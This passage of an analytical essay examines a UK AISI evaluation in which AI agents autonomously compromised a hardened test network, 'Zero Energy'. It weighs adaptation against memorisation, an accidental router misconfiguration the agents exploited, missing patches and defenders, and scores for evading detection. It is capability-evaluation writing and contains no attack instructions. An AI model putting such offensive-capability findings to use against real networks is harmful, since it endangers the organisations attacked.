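A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

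Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares making a test with passing it. A useful comparison would be with human attackers on the same network. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference.

The token figures help a little, because they show that a larger budget alone can't explain the improvement since April. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs would have fit within the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones. The first version of Mythos Preview failed seven times out of ten with that budget, on an easier network with a planted route.

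GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can solve this range reliably. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 74% to 100%, but that interval applies only to further runs on the same network. The evaluator has a sample of only one network from which to estimate how often the model would succeed on others of similar difficulty.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. On a range with a planted route, evaluators could measure how close it came by counting the steps it completed. Zero Energy has no official list of steps, so evaluators have to measure partial progress by results, such as control of a first machine or entry to another group of accounts.

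Failure on an unplanted range is also hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the range is solvable until some agent succeeds. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, its failures could have meant either that the agent was a weak attacker or that the network had no way in. The Astra runs produced the first working solutions, which showed that a way in existed.

### Hypotheses, experiments and repaired tools

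AISI attributes the successes to more than known techniques. According to its technical report, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz adds that the work drew on protocol analysis (studying the rules programs use to exchange messages), the inner workings of operating systems, and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

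If the description is accurate, it is better evidence of adaptation than the 23 successes, because an agent following a memorised sequence would have little reason to design experiments or repair tools. An agent that designs an experiment has an expectation that the result can contradict. Repairing a tool suggests that the agent saw it fail and traced the fault to the tool, where a less careful agent might have decided that the target was secure.

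AISI's description is still a summary of many long runs, and it does not show how the models behaved when a hypothesis turned out to be wrong. It would fit an agent that formed ten hypotheses, disproved nine and moved on promptly each time, but also one that held on to the first for eight hours before trying the second. Coding the surprise points in the transcripts would distinguish these cases.

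Some runs may have included long detours, judging by the run times. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took nearly three times as long as its fastest, on the same network and with the same objective. Part of that difference could be due to luck in which lead the agent followed first, or to variation in server speed. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but time and cost alone don't show whether the newer model wasted fewer attempts or just worked faster.

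### What memory can and can't explain

The models are very unlikely to have memorised a solution to Zero Energy. They solved it the first time AISI used it, so no earlier contestant could have posted a write-up. They couldn't search for help, and the designers had no intended solution that could have leaked. These conditions protect against contamination better than rewriting an old challenge can, because the method for solving a rewritten challenge has already been published.

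That protection may weaken over time, because AISI has published a technical report on the range and later models may train on it. How much this helps them will depend on how fully the report describes the successful attacks and how much AISI changes the range in the next version.

Zero Energy uses Windows and other widely documented technology, so a model can still know a great deal about how its components work and how attackers have abused them. The Astra models may have combined familiar techniques, which raises the question of whether that counts as adaptation.

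It can, because choosing and ordering the techniques is itself planning. Fifty techniques can form about 10¹⁷ different ten-step sequences if techniques can be repeated. Most of these would be useless, and which ones work depends on the network, so an agent that knows all 50 techniques still has to find out from an unfamiliar target which sequence works there.

The objection to this is that attacks on company networks tend to follow the same outline: get a foothold, steal credentials, move to better-placed machines and take over the servers that control the accounts. An agent could have memorised the outline and filled in the details by trial and error. That would involve less planning than choosing among all the possible chains of steps, because the outline rules out nearly all of them.

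GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a rough check on how far the outline gets a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra on separate, self-contained tasks in network attack simulation, so both evidently knew the standard methods and could carry them out. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run. Competence in standard network attacks was apparently not enough to solve it, at least within the time and tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol had.

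The reason for the difference is less clear. The stronger models may have replanned better, but Irregular also measured a larger gap in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. If Zero Energy depended on finding a weakness that only the stronger models could recognise, GPT-5.6 Sol could have replanned sensibly and still failed.

An agent can also recombine familiar techniques without replanning. If it studies the network thoroughly and then builds an attack chain that works the first time, it has fitted its plan to the target without having to revise it. A 15-hour attack is unlikely to go this way from start to finish, but parts of it could.

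### An unintended foothold

The range also differed from its design because a mistake in the router's settings let the models pass off their connections as internal ones. They could therefore reach protected services and the servers controlling the accounts without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no credentials, but AISI regards them as having in effect started from assumed compromise, as though an attacker had already gained a foothold.

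This removes much of the evidence about breaking in from outside. It also makes the starting point more like that of The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, which both assume the attacker already has network access. The comparison between the ranges is therefore mainly about what an agent can do once inside.

Nobody had planned the mistake, so no documentation could have led the models to expect it, and their instructions contained only the objective. A model that used the opening it created presumably had to notice it and work out what it allowed. As in RAND's piggy-back attack, the surprise made the task easier, so using it shows alertness more than a willingness to give up a failing plan.

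The successes also show only that Zero Energy has a way in when the router has this fault. There may be no other way in once the fault is corrected, so if agents then start to fail, AISI will need to check that one exists before attributing the failures to the agents. The next version will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a deliberate foothold inside it. That should show how much of the difficulty lies in breaking in and how much in moving around afterwards.

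### How hardened was the network?

Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The 11 successes on Zero Energy, which AISI describes as hardened, do not necessarily contradict this, because the word covers a range of conditions. Zero Energy lacked several protections that a well-run company might have.

AISI had switched off a group of Windows features that isolate sensitive data, including one that protects stored credentials, because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This may have made some credential theft easier. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. On an up-to-date network, patches might have blocked some steps and forced the agent to find another route.

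The largest omission was a security team. Protection software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack, so what a model learned in the first hour was probably still true in the fifteenth. A 15-hour attack also gives a defender a long time to notice it. Irregular's figures suggest that evading detection may be a separate weakness. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so whatever allowed it to solve Zero Energy hardly helped it avoid detection.

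The NCSC takes the result seriously in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, but cautions against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency expects such attacks to be detectable. It also thinks the latest models could possibly, perhaps probably, compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards.

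Other conditions do not clearly help or hinder the attacker. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search. The lack of old systems matters for a study of replanning because a real network differs most from the manual where its systems are old and half-documented. A network built to good practice may be secure but contain few surprises.

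AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. This was the right choice for measuring ability, because refusals would have made GPT-5.6 Sol's failures even harder to explain. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human giving directions could improve them.

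AISI ran no matched variants of the range, so its results don't measure how much the models' performance would drop if one part of it changed. Evaluators could use the 23 successful transcripts to decide what to change first. If every run used the same weakness at some stage, they could fix that weakness, confirm that another route exists and run the models again. If the runs took several different routes, that would already show that success didn't depend on a single weakness, and evaluators could start by reading the runs that switched routes partway.
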